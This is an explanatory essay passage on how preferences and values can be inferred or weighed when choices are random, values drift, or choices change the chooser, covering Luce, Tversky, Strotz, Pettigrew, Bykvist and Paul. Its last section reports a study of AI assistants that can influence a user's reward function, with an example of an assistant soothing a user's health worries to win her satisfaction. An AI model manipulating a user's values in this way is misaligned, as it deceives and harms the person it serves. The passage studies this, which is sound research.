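This is awkward for theories on which her good is what she would want if she were fully informed, because what she would want is also a counterfactual matter. On Lewis's account, it is false that she would want the orchard and also false that she would want the pond.

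Weighting by chance is less helpful here. In the virus case, Ada had one ranking and the chances applied to the outcomes, whereas here they apply to the rankings themselves. To average the rankings, someone would have to decide how a strong preference in one informed state compares with a strong preference in the other. One could instead use the more probable ranking, but its probability of 0.6 only measures how likely Ada is to end up with it and doesn't show that it has more authority.

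Psychologists and economists have studied random choice for a long time, mainly because people often choose differently when offered the same options twice. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a simple rule. Each option $x$ has a positive strength $v(x)$, and the probability of choosing it from a set $S$ is its share of the total strength:

$$P(x \mid S)=\frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} v(y)}$$

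If the orchard has strength 6, the pasture 3 and the pond 1, Ada chooses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If the pond becomes unavailable, she chooses the orchard two thirds of the time and the pasture one third, so she is still twice as likely to choose the orchard as the pasture.

This constant ratio sometimes leads to odd results. Suppose Ada can choose only between the orchard and the pasture, and someone then offers a second pasture that differs only in the colour of its gate. If the orchard has a strength of 6 and each pasture has a strength of 3, the probability that she chooses the orchard falls from two thirds to one half, even though a pasture with a different gate shouldn't make her less likely to choose the orchard.

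Random utility models are more flexible. They give each option a utility with a fixed part and a random part,

$$U(x)=u(x)+\varepsilon(x),$$

and the person chooses whichever option has the highest total at that moment. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the result is Luce's rule, with strengths that grow exponentially with $u(x)$. If they are correlated, the model can deal with the two pastures, because whatever makes Ada fond of one on a given day makes her fond of the other.

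Whether Ada has a best option depends on what the random part represents, which the equation doesn't specify. If it represents mistakes, such as misreading a label, then $u$ gives her values, and the option with the highest $u$ is best even on days when she picks another. If it represents real changes in what she wants, the best option changes from day to day. Economists often use it for influences they can't observe, in which case Ada's choices look random only to them.

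### Consistent rankings that look circular

Suppose Ada's ranking really does vary at random. Each day she has one of the three rankings that produced a circle when her informed versions voted (orchard, pasture, pond; pasture, pond, orchard; pond, orchard, pasture), and all three are equally likely. When offered two of the options, she chooses as follows:

| Choice | More frequent choice | How often |
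|---|---|---|
| Orchard or pasture | Orchard | 2/3 |
| Pasture or pond | Pasture | 2/3 |
| Pond or orchard | Pond | 2/3 |

Here the circle comes from one person's preferences on different days, although on any one day she ranks the options consistently and has a clear favorite. So no option is best by what she usually prefers. Counting how often each option comes first doesn't identify a best option either, because each comes first a third of the time.

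No set of strengths in Luce's rule could produce this pattern. The orchard would have to be twice as strong as the pasture, the pasture twice as strong as the pond, and the pond twice as strong as the orchard, which would make the orchard eight times as strong as itself.

Someone who saw only the frequencies might conclude that Ada has circular preferences. In a well-known experiment of 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for such preferences using five gambles:

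| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | \$5.00 | \$1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | \$4.75 | \$1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | \$4.50 | \$1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | \$4.25 | \$1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | \$4.00 | \$1.83 |

He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so the small difference between neighbouring gambles was hard to see. He expected people to ignore it and take the larger prize, choosing A over B, B over C, and so on. But the difference between A and E was easy to see, so he expected them to choose E over A.

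Tversky first tested 18 Harvard students and picked eight who seemed likely to choose in this way. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Most of the eight showed the circular pattern in their majority choices. Because he had selected them, the result doesn't show how common the pattern is.

In 2011 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues challenged the inference from majority choices to circular preferences, because someone whose ranking varies can, like Ada, produce a circle of majorities without ever having a circular ranking. They tested a model in which a person has a consistent ranking of the gambles at each choice, but the ranking can vary among the 120 possible orders from one choice to the next.

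This model still rules out some patterns. A consistent ranking without ties makes either one or two of these claims true: the orchard beats the pasture, the pasture beats the pond, and the pond beats the orchard. So however Ada's rankings vary, the probabilities of the three claims must add up to between 1 and 2. Hers add up to exactly 2. If each were 0.7, they would add up to 2.1, and no mixture of consistent rankings could explain them. With five gambles, there are more sets of three to check, but the same limits apply to each.

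Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered data from Tversky's experiment and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the data sets were consistent with transitive preferences. This seems a good reason not to treat Tversky's experiment as proof that people have circular rankings, but it doesn't prove that they don't. If Ada had a fixed circular ranking and chose against it by mistake a third of the time, the table of her choices would look exactly the same.

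An experimenter could ask her about all three pairs on the same day. If she has a consistent ranking each day and makes no mistakes, her answers will never form a circle. If she has a circular ranking and makes independent mistakes a third of the time, her answers will form a circle on a third of the days, since $(2/3)^3 + (1/3)^3 = 1/3$. This test works only if her ranking doesn't change during the day and her mistakes are independent.

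### Can behaviour separate values from mistakes?

Without assumptions of this kind, we can't separate what someone values from how poorly she pursues it, even with a complete record of her behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this result in the context of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program infers a person's goals from what she does.

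They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ represents her values by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all her skill, bias and carelessness. Her behaviour is a policy $\pi$, which specifies what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if $p(R)=\pi$. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works.

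The proof is very short. Choose any reward function at all. Now take a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. The two are compatible with her behaviour, so her behaviour rules out no reward function. If Ada always plants orchards, for instance, at least three explanations fit:

| Ada's values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| She likes orchards most | She picks what she likes most |
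| She likes orchards least | She picks what she likes least |
| She has no preference | She plants orchards whatever she values |

Watching her in more fields doesn't help, because each explanation can cover everything she would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever someone does to help her, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss. Since behaviour rules out no reward function, the helper can't exclude that one.

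The natural reply is that the last two explanations are silly and that we should prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward function can work out the behaviour by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no compatible pair is much simpler than the behaviour itself.
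2. A short program can also turn the behaviour into an explanation like those in the table. For the explanation on which Ada always gets what she wants, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.
3. These explanations are therefore almost as simple as any compatible explanation can be.

Simplicity can't even distinguish a person's values from their opposite. Suppose we start with the true account of Ada, including her ordinary weaknesses, then reverse both her values and her planner, so that the planner treats every reward function as its negative. The two changes cancel out, so the new account predicts the same behaviour, and it takes only a little more code to describe.

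The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true account is the shortest. The argument therefore assumes a reasonable language, in which simple operations like reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true account is more complex than the silly ones, and they support this with examples but don't prove it. In one experiment, how much people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to include the exact size of every such effect. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, as in the Allais puzzle.

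To get further, an observer has to assume something about the person's values or planning that her behaviour doesn't show. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Economists who infer preferences from choices usually assume that people choose what they prefer. This often works well enough, but it treats every failure as something the person wanted. A weaker assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often, with probabilities given by the exponential version of Luce's rule. This allows for occasional slips but not systematic ones, so someone who plans to save money every month and never does would still seem to prefer spending it. Other researchers assume particular kinds of bias, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer those biases and the person's preferences together.

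Later work has tried to assume less. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases* (2019) describes a program that starts by treating the person as noisily rational, then adjusts its model of her planning to fit what she does. The method assumes either that her planning is close to noisily rational or that her goals are known in some examples, from which the program can learn how she plans. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have since found that even a small error in the assumed model of planning can lead to a very inaccurate picture of what someone values.

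People do often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Such assumptions are probably part of what we mean by valuing something. For example, if Ada smiles at her trees and cries when they die, we don't seriously consider that she hates them and is bad at avoiding them.

The proof also concerns only Ada's behaviour, but there are also facts about what she feels and how her brain produces her choices. If nothing in her brain picks out the worst option and then pursues it, the explanation that she always aims at what she likes least describes her poorly. But these facts may not settle every case. Suppose a chance event in her brain makes her choose the pond a third of the time, that she feels a real wish for water when it does, and that she has no view about whether to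 trust the wish. Even if a neuroscientist described the event completely, someone would still have to decide whether it changed what Ada values or was an error in how she pursues it.

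## If values drift over time, which values set the standard?

Suppose Ada's world is deterministic again and she knows every fact that bears on her choice, but her values will change. She now values the orchard, the pasture and the pond at 10, 7 and 0. When she is older, she will value them at 2, 7 and 9, whatever she does with the field. (Choices that change the chooser's values raise further problems.) She has to pick one use permanently, so she can't have the orchard now and the pond later.

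One way to combine the two sets of values is to give her present values a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and her later values the remaining $1-w$.

| Use of the field | Value now | Value later | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 10 | 2 | $2+8w$ |
| Pasture | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Pond | 0 | 9 | $9-9w$ |

The orchard is best if $w$ is above 5/8, the pond is best if $w$ is below 2/9, and the pasture is best in between. With equal weights the pasture is best, although it is never Ada's favourite. A complete record of what she values at every moment of her life would not include $w$, so choosing $w$ takes an argument or a further value judgment.

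### What counts as drift

Not every apparent change in values is drift. Ada may lose interest in the orchard only because she learns the soil is poisoned. A person can also want different things at different times because of the same value. A mother who wants her daughter to have what she needs will buy nappies one year and schoolbooks a few years later. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. If he cares only about enjoying himself, he should keep his £50, and his values needn't change, since the only difference is in what he enjoys.

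Ranking whole histories helps separate these cases from drift, because a history includes Erik's age and how the ride feels to him. Ada's values drift only if she ranks the same histories differently at two times while knowing all the facts at both. Pettigrew gives the example of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. Fernando can't reverse the decision. He would like to accept, but he knows that after he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

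Drift is hard to distinguish from correcting a mistake about what matters. Someone who abandons a cruel ideal usually thinks she has corrected a mistake. If some things are worth valuing regardless of what anyone wants, she may be right. If so, her later values should set the standard because they are better. But if what is best for her depends only on what she values, neither set of values is mistaken just because it differs from the other.

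### Whose say, and when?

The simplest standard is the agent's present values, since those are what she acts on. Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman shows its appeal. The nobleman will inherit large estates, and as a socialist he intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He should do this, judged by the values he has when he signs.

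But an agent's present values change over time. When the nobleman is middle-aged, getting the land back may be best by his present values. Similarly, the orchard is best for Ada now and the pond will be best for her later, although the three histories she is comparing haven't changed. On this standard, "the best world for Ada" refers to a definite world only once someone specifies a date. The standard also permits a young person to ruin her old age if she doesn't care about it.

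Counting all the values an agent has over her life avoids favouring any one date. If Ada will have her present values for 10 years and her later ones for 30, then $w$ is 1/4 and the pasture beats the pond by 7 to 6.75. If she lives ten years longer, $w$ falls to 1/5 and the pond wins with 7.2.

But this gives weight to values she has given up. Richard Brandt imagined a boy of six who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. At fifty he no longer wants to, and it seems absurd that he should ride it to please the boy he was. Franklin-Hall (2024) adds in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that if past desires counted, people would need to keep track of how long they had wanted things, because longer-held desires would count for more. Suppose someone spent decades wanting doctors to prolong her life no matter what, changed her mind last year, and is now permanently unconscious. Adding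 up her desires over time would favour the wish she had abandoned.

One could reply that such desires are often conditional. The boy may have wanted the ride only if he would still enjoy it. But when Parfit was young, he wanted to be a poet, and he insisted that this desire did not depend on his continuing to have it. Even so, he could not believe that it gave him a reason to write poems years later.

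Perhaps a preference about a given time should be judged by the agent's values at that time. The boy's wish was about his fiftieth birthday, so the man of fifty decides. This seems right when the result matters only to the person who lives through it. It helps less in the nobleman's case, because the gift of land matters mainly to the peasants, and it isn't obvious that their welfare concerns his middle age more than his youth. People also care about what happens after they die, when they will have no values, and about the shape of their lives as a whole.

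A final possibility is to use the values the agent ends up with, when she has the most experience. Franklin-Hall accepts that experience gives some reason to trust later values, but points out that this reason disappears if her judgement has got worse. The agent may also hold her final values only briefly. Ada could love her pond for thirty years and then spend her last week wishing for a car park. And if she died before her values changed at all, the orchard would be best for her, so the best use of the field would depend on when she died.

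Parfit noticed that discarded values differ from discarded desires. If Ada comes to believe that ponds are more worthwhile than orchards, she must think her new view is better supported than her old one, so to her the old one has no more force than any other belief she has given up. An observer needn't agree, because young Ada would have rejected her later values just as firmly.

Franklin-Hall sides with the later Ada because making up one's mind happens over time. To take Ada's values seriously as judgements, an observer has to treat the later ones as revisions of the earlier ones. This is a good argument against counting values that someone has already revised, but it doesn't help as much with values she hasn't yet adopted. For those, Franklin-Hall advises that if Ada expects to judge better in future, she should try to adopt those values now, and if she expects to judge worse, she should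 disregard them. The nobleman could accept this advice and sign the document, since he expects his future judgement to be corrupt.

### Plans that a later self abandons

People can also disagree with their later selves when their tastes stay the same and only their distance in time from an event changes. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Strotz studied someone who gives less weight to more distant benefits.

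Suppose Ada has some timber that becomes more valuable as it grows, and she can fell it this year, next year or the year after. She gives a weight of 1 to benefits this year, 0.5 to benefits a year away and 0.4 to benefits two years away.

| When she fells it | Value at that time | Value seen from this year | Value seen from next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 5.5 | 5.5 | |
| Next year | 10 | 5 | 10 |
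| The year after | 15 | 6 | 7.5 |

Her best plan this year is to wait two years. But next year she will prefer to fell the timber at once, even though she has learned nothing new and the timber has grown exactly as she expected.

Strotz proved that, in his model, people are sure to keep to their plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate, giving a benefit $t$ years away a weight of $k^t$ for some constant $k$. If $k$ is 0.8, Ada's three options are worth 5.5, 8 and 9.6 this year. Next year the remaining two will be worth 10 and 12, so she waits as planned. Each extra year of delay reduces a benefit's value by the same proportion, however far off that year is. With her original weights, the second year of delay reduced a benefit's value by only a fifth when that year was distant, but by half when it was close.

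The change in weight has to come from how far away a date is, not from which date it is. Strotz might give extra weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, but that weight would stay the same as the day approached, so it wouldn't upset his plans.

Someone who foresees the problem has two strategies. Ada could precommit, for example by signing a contract that fines her if she fells the timber early. Or she could consider only plans that she will follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. She knows that if she waits, she will fell the timber next year, which is worth only 5 to her now, so it is better to fell it today for 5.5. If she doesn't foresee her change of plan, she waits, expecting 6, and gets 5.

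Another economist, Peter Hammond, gave the example of a potential addict who would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to continue. If he ignores this, he starts, planning to stop, and becomes an addict. If he takes it into account and can't commit himself in advance to stopping, he never starts.

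This affects which histories belong in an agent's set of options. The potential addict can't bring about the history in which he takes the drug and then stops just by deciding on it now, even though it looks possible because nobody will force him to continue. So the best history open to him at the start is the one without the drug.

Consistent planning is a way for an agent to pursue her present ranking when her later selves won't cooperate, but it doesn't settle whether that ranking should count for more than theirs. Strotz recognised this, and wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He suggested trusting people to divide benefits between future years as long as none of the years is close. For example, Mr Smith in 1955 can judge fairly between his 1960 self and his 1970 self. This is sensible when the problem is impatience, because both years are too far away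 to tempt him. It doesn't help with Ada's field, because her present love of orchards affects how she judges every future year.

Changing tastes don't always cause conflict. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives conditions under which people choose the same plan whether or not they foresee their changes of taste, and a person with fixed tastes could have chosen that plan too. So sticking to a plan doesn't show that a person's values have stayed the same.

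### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew spent more than a decade wondering whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected that parenthood might change what he valued. In a later essay, Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, describes himself as a corporate entity made up of selves with different values. He proposes that such an entity should decide by averaging. If $U_i(s)$ is the utility of outcome $s$ for the self at time $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is that self's weight, then

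$$U(s)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,U_i(s), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

The person should choose the option with the highest expected value of $U$. The calculation for Ada's field is a case with two selves and no uncertainty.

Pettigrew averages only utilities. For probabilities, he uses the person's present beliefs, because all her selves want accurate beliefs, and her present beliefs should already take account of what she knows about her other selves' beliefs. Utilities are different if there are no correct ones to aim at. A later self who loves ponds could fairly complain if Ada used only her present utilities.

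The formula doesn't set the weights, and Pettigrew devotes the second half of the book to them. Strotz's problem returns if an agent gives more weight to nearer selves, as seems natural. Suppose Ada always gives 0.7 to whichever values she has at the time and 0.3 to the others. At first, the orchard beats the pasture by 7.6 to 7. When she is older, the orchard scores only 4.4, and she wishes she had chosen the pasture. Her rule hasn't changed, but it now gives the larger weight to her later values. She could avoid this by giving each self a weight that doesn't depend on when she does the calculation. Equal weights would work, but so would many others.

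Averaging also requires a common scale. Multiplying all Ada's later scores by the same positive number wouldn't change any choice her later self would make, but it can change which option has the highest average. With equal weights and the original scores, the pasture wins. If we halve the later scores to 1, 3.5 and 4.5, the orchard wins by 5.5 to 5.25. If we multiply the original later scores by four, the pond beats the pasture by 18 to 17.5. As Strotz saw, this is the familiar problem of comparing utilities between different people.

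One solution Pettigrew discusses is the Zero-One Rule, which sets each self's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Ada's present scores become 1, 0.7 and 0, and her later ones 0, 0.71 and 1. The orchard then needs a weight above about 0.70 to win, instead of 0.625. But the rule treats a self who cares passionately about the field the same as one who barely cares.

Another approach is to look for outcomes whose value stays fixed. Setting a scale takes two such outcomes, and the pasture, with its constant score of 7, is at most one. Ada's choices alone also can't show that the pasture has kept its value, because they would look the same if we wrote her later scores in different units.

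Pettigrew also considers an objection from the philosopher Matthias Hild, that the result can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose that last year Ada valued a fruitful orchard at 10 and a barren one at 0. She thought they were equally likely, so planting an orchard was worth 5 to her. She now knows the chance of fruit is 90%. If we average in last year's value for planting an orchard, we use 5, but if we apply this year's probabilities to last year's values for the two outcomes, we use 9.

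Pettigrew answers by describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves ever cares about. This gives 9, which seems right because it keeps what Ada used to value and leaves out what she merely didn't know.

His illustration in the 2018 draft is less convincing. Not adopting a child called Sophie scores 1. Adopting her scores 2 if he describes the outcome simply as adopting her, but 0 if he separates an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one. The calculation assumes a one in three chance that he will become certain of Sophie's temperament and be wrong. If he learns only truths, as his theory assumes, both descriptions give 2.

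A more basic objection is that a person's selves aren't like members of a committee. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has lost all interest in that and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Under Pettigrew's formula, she should join the band if her past selves get enough weight. Franklin-Hall thinks that weighing discarded values this way fails to treat them as values, since values are judgements that people can revise. The formula can avoid this result by giving her past selves little or no weight, but then the argument about revision is what justifies that choice of weights.

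### Former values in dementia

The argument that later values replace earlier ones assumes that the person has changed her mind, but dementia can remove a value without that happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a patient who identified deeply with her intellect and, while she was well, asked not to have her life prolonged if she developed dementia. Now that she has it, she no longer cares about her intellect and enjoys gardening and music.

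Rebecca Dresser argues that her carers should consider only her present and future interests. They can't improve her past, and Dresser thinks it makes no sense to say that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of people too impaired to care about them.

Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in having enjoyable experiences, and they end when the enjoyment does, so nobody needs to give a grown woman the dolls she wanted as a child. Critical interests are interests in the success of what a person values, and these can outlast her awareness. For example, it makes sense to look after a sailor's beloved wooden boat for his sake even after he has died. Dworkin thought that once a patient can no longer act on her own convictions, the critical interests she formed earlier should take priority.

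Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that former values can eventually take over, but she sets a lower threshold for respecting present ones. Someone with moderate Alzheimer's may still value her family even when she is too confused to act on her love for them. In that case her present values have authority, and her carers should help her act on them. Jaworska later argued that caring about something is enough, even without judging it to be good. Seana Shiffrin emphasizes the ability to make choices and control one's own experience, which many patients keep for longer.

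Franklin-Hall objects to making everything depend on a threshold. In his example, Ms. Bell used to think it important to keep the family heirlooms, but at eighty-five she happily gives them away to neighbours. On Jaworska's view, her old wish no longer counts because she still cares about other things. If by eighty-eight she cares about nothing, the old wish counts again. It would be strange for her interest in the heirlooms to disappear and then return.

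Franklin-Hall proposes looking at each value separately and asking whether the person could still understand why she had it. If she could, she is responsible for giving it up, and her present view replaces it. He contrasts two men. Don wanted to stay a bachelor all his life but is now a contented husband and father. He can still see what appealed to him about having no family responsibilities, so he has revised his values. Mr. O'Connor, an example from Jaworska, was a devout man who thought it unacceptable to refuse life-saving treatment. Alzheimer's disease has worn away his religious beliefs, and in his grief for his wife he says he is ready to die. If he can no longer understand his old convictions, he hasn't revised them. Franklin-Hall concludes that they still bear on Mr. O'Connor's good, alongside what he cares about now.

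Jennifer Hawkins defends the opposite view, that something benefits a person at a given time only if she responds well to it then, or would if she knew about it. Franklin-Hall answers with the case of Jay, who abandoned his family and longs for his daughter's forgiveness. She finally leaves him a message forgiving him, but he is so ill that it only annoys him, and he dies soon afterwards. It seems wrong to conclude that her forgiveness did him no good. Franklin-Hall thinks that if we ignore Jay's reaction because illness had distorted it, we need little further argument to do the same for dementia.

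The step from Jay's case to advanced dementia seems larger than that. Jay would have welcomed the message if he had felt better for an afternoon, so he presumably still had the value while he was miserable. Someone with advanced dementia may have nothing left of the old value.

Other philosophers question whether the earlier person's interests carry over. If a drastic psychological change creates a new individual, the earlier person seems to have no more right to govern the new one than a stranger would. Jeff McMahan holds that the individual may survive, but that her concern for her earlier or later self should weaken as the psychological links between them weaken. He still favours the earlier self when her interests conflict with those of a patient who is no longer a person, partly because the earlier self's interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. Jaworska disagrees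 about cases like the woman who enjoys her garden, arguing that a period of senility can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, whereas the patient's survival is at stake.

When a person's former and present values conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests asking what she would have wanted just before the illness if she could observe her later self, sympathised with what that self cares about, and knew she was about to take her place. This resembles Railton's ideal advisor, except that the advisor is the person at a particular time. The test gives some priority to the earlier outlook, which Franklin-Hall defends by arguing that only the unimpaired person can consider both outlooks.

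Suppose Ada's values shift from 10, 7 and 0 to 2, 7 and 9 because she has spent years thinking about what she wants from her land. On this view, her love of orchards no longer counts once she has given it up. If dementia causes the same shift by destroying her understanding of why she loved orchards, that love still counts for something. So the six scores alone can't determine the right value of $w$. Franklin-Hall also accepts that the ability to understand an old value comes in degrees, so in cases between these two, someone still has to judge how much of the change came from Ada's own thinking and how much from the disease.

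## What if a choice changes the values by which it is judged?

So far, Ada's values have changed regardless of what she did with her field. Now suppose that what she does with the field changes them. She is choosing between the orchard and the pasture, likes them equally now, and knows how living with each would affect her.

| What Ada does | Later value of orchard | Later value of pasture |
|---|---|---|
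| Plants the orchard | 4 | 6 |
| Keeps the pasture | 9 | 5 |

If she plants the orchard, the pruning and the wasps will make her wish she had kept the pasture. If she keeps the pasture, she will look at other people's blossom every spring and wish she had planted the orchard. The choice is self-defeating, because each option gives her values by which the other is better.

If Ada had a different temperament, she might grow fond of whatever she chose.

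| What Ada does | Later value of orchard | Later value of pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Plants the orchard | 8 | 3 |
| Keeps the pasture | 3 | 6 |

This choice is self-endorsing, because each option is best by the values it produces. The two options aren't tied, since whichever one Ada picks, she will later think the other would have been much worse.

Ada has full information in both cases, including about her own future mind. What she lacks is a single ranking to apply it to.

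### Judging each life by the person who leads it

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) gives an example of each kind. If a man marries, he will adopt such high standards for marriage that he will prefer being single, but if he stays single, his standards will be lower and he will prefer being married. A philosopher can take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life he chooses.

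Two seemingly obvious principles conflict in cases like these. The first is that a life is good for a person if she would favour it while leading it. The second, which Bykvist calls Dominance, is that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. Suppose someone leading a quiet life would feel neutral about it (0) and dislike the thought of an adventurous one (−2). If she led the adventurous life, she would like it (6) but think a quiet one even better (8). By Dominance, the quiet life is better for her, since she would prefer it either way. By the first principle, the adventurous life is good for her and the quiet one isn't, so the quiet one can't be better.

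Bykvist gives up Dominance. He imagines a person who would detest two lives equally (−20 each) if she led the first, and love them equally (20 each) if she led the second. She never prefers either life to the other, but it is absurd to conclude that the two are equally good for her, because she would hate leading the first and love leading the second.

His solution is to compare how much the person would favour each life if she were leading it. He calls this thinking diagonally, because it uses only the numbers on the diagonal of the table. In Ada's first table, the orchard scores 4 and the pasture 5, so the pasture is better. In the second, the orchard is better, by 8 to 6. The orchard-owner's view of the pasture doesn't count, because she isn't living that life. Bykvist had reached the same conclusion in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), and McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister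 Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, agrees with the solution in its broadest form.

One could instead average each column, which counts every possible Ada's preferences about every option. In the first table this gives the orchard 6.5 and the pasture 5.5, which reverses Bykvist's verdict. But in his example of the person who would hate one life and love the other, both columns average zero. Adding a third option can also change how averaging ranks the first two. Suppose Ada would prefer the first of two lives whichever of them she led, but she could also move to a monastery, where she would come to prefer the second. Bykvist sees no reason to count the preferences of a monk she never becomes, unless the monk is better informed or more rational.

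Another approach is to judge the options by the values Ada will actually have. In the second table, the orchard is best if she plants it, and the pasture is best if she doesn't. She would have to predict her choice to work out which option is best, and Bykvist, much like Levi, thinks she can't deliberate about a choice she has already predicted. Under a related test, an option is acceptable if it is best by the values it leads to. Both options in the second table pass this test, but neither option in the first does.

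More information might remove some conflicts. If a bachelor favours marriage only on condition that he would still favour it once married, he will lose interest when he learns that he wouldn't. But people don't usually hold their ideals on that condition. The young Parfit's wish to be a poet, for example, didn't depend on his still having that wish later.

Bykvist argues that Ada's regret should not count separately against an option, because the scores are for her life as a whole and already include the unpleasantness of any regret she feels.

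The diagonal rule seems the most natural of these answers, but it needs a common scale for different possible selves. If we double both of the pasture-owner's scores in the second table, her preferences stay the same, but the pasture now wins by 12 to 8. The same problem arose when we averaged over Ada's selves at different times. Bykvist points out that people often make such comparisons, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He rightly adds that no common scale is needed if Ada would like one life and dislike the other, but in this case she would like both.

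The rule also seems to favour becoming easy to please. If an operation would make Ada adore a field of mud, then mud might be best for her under the rule. Bykvist avoids this by assuming that the attitudes in his tables are rational, autonomous and authentic, and that the lives are equally worthwhile in other respects. So his rule can rank Ada's options only after someone has decided which ways of changing her leave her attitudes autonomous.

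### Choosing a life you can't imagine

The diagonal rule also requires Ada to know how she would feel about each life while living it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some of life's largest decisions, nobody can know this in advance. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and also changes their central preferences.

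Paul's main example is having a first child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, she argues that it isn't rational to decide either to have a child or to remain childless by imagining what having one would be like.

In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) asks her audience to imagine a single chance to become vampires, who are immortal and drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All their friends and relatives have already converted and say it is wonderful. Their testimony is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are judging by vampire values. If the choice is self-endorsing, people who stayed human would be just as glad they had.

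Many replies to Paul deny that people are so ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* divides them into two groups. Some appeal to similar experiences. Elizabeth Harman suggests that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like, and Nathaniel Sharadin points out that prospective parents can know they will be short of sleep and money, and may know well what that is like. Others blame a lack of imagination. Amy Kind thinks that a person can start by imagining an evening's babysitting and build up gradually to imagining parenthood, which she considers harder but not a different kind of task.

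Paul replies to Harman that parenthood would not be transformative for someone whose earlier experience was similar enough, because she had already been through the transformation. This is consistent, but it makes Paul's claim less alarming, because fewer people may then face a transformative choice when they decide whether to have children. Paul's argument is more convincing for experiences that are not much like any others, such as gaining a new sense.

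Sarah Moss argues that statistics about other people may not solve the problem, because they may not give a person knowledge of even her own chances. Suppose that half of those who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one can't simply apply the first figure to herself. It may be especially hard to tell which group one belongs to when the experience is transformative.

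These replies concern what Ada can know, but her two tables remain puzzling even if she knows everything in them. Not knowing how orchards would affect her would at most leave her optimum unknown. The change in her values makes the optimum itself unclear. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event from choices that themselves transform the chooser, and argues that the first kind raises no difficulty for standard approaches to rational choice. Ada's choice is of the first kind, since the years among the trees change her. Standard decision theory can describe her situation by treating her later feelings as part of each outcome. But it then needs her utilities for those outcomes, and if she would assign different ones now and later, the theory doesn't determine which to use.

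### A model in which the values can change

In these examples Ada makes the choice that changes her. The problem is worse if somebody else chooses for her and can change her values to fit the choice. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems in that position. In their opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than helping her eat vegetables.

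Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. At each step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

They add a variable $\theta$ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes whatever affects how she evaluates things. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The AI's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world, so the model specifies the probability of each new pair:

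$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total of $R_\theta$ under a policy $\pi$. A policy $\pi^*$ is optimal with respect to a particular $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher total:

$$EU_\theta(\pi^*)\ge EU_\theta(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

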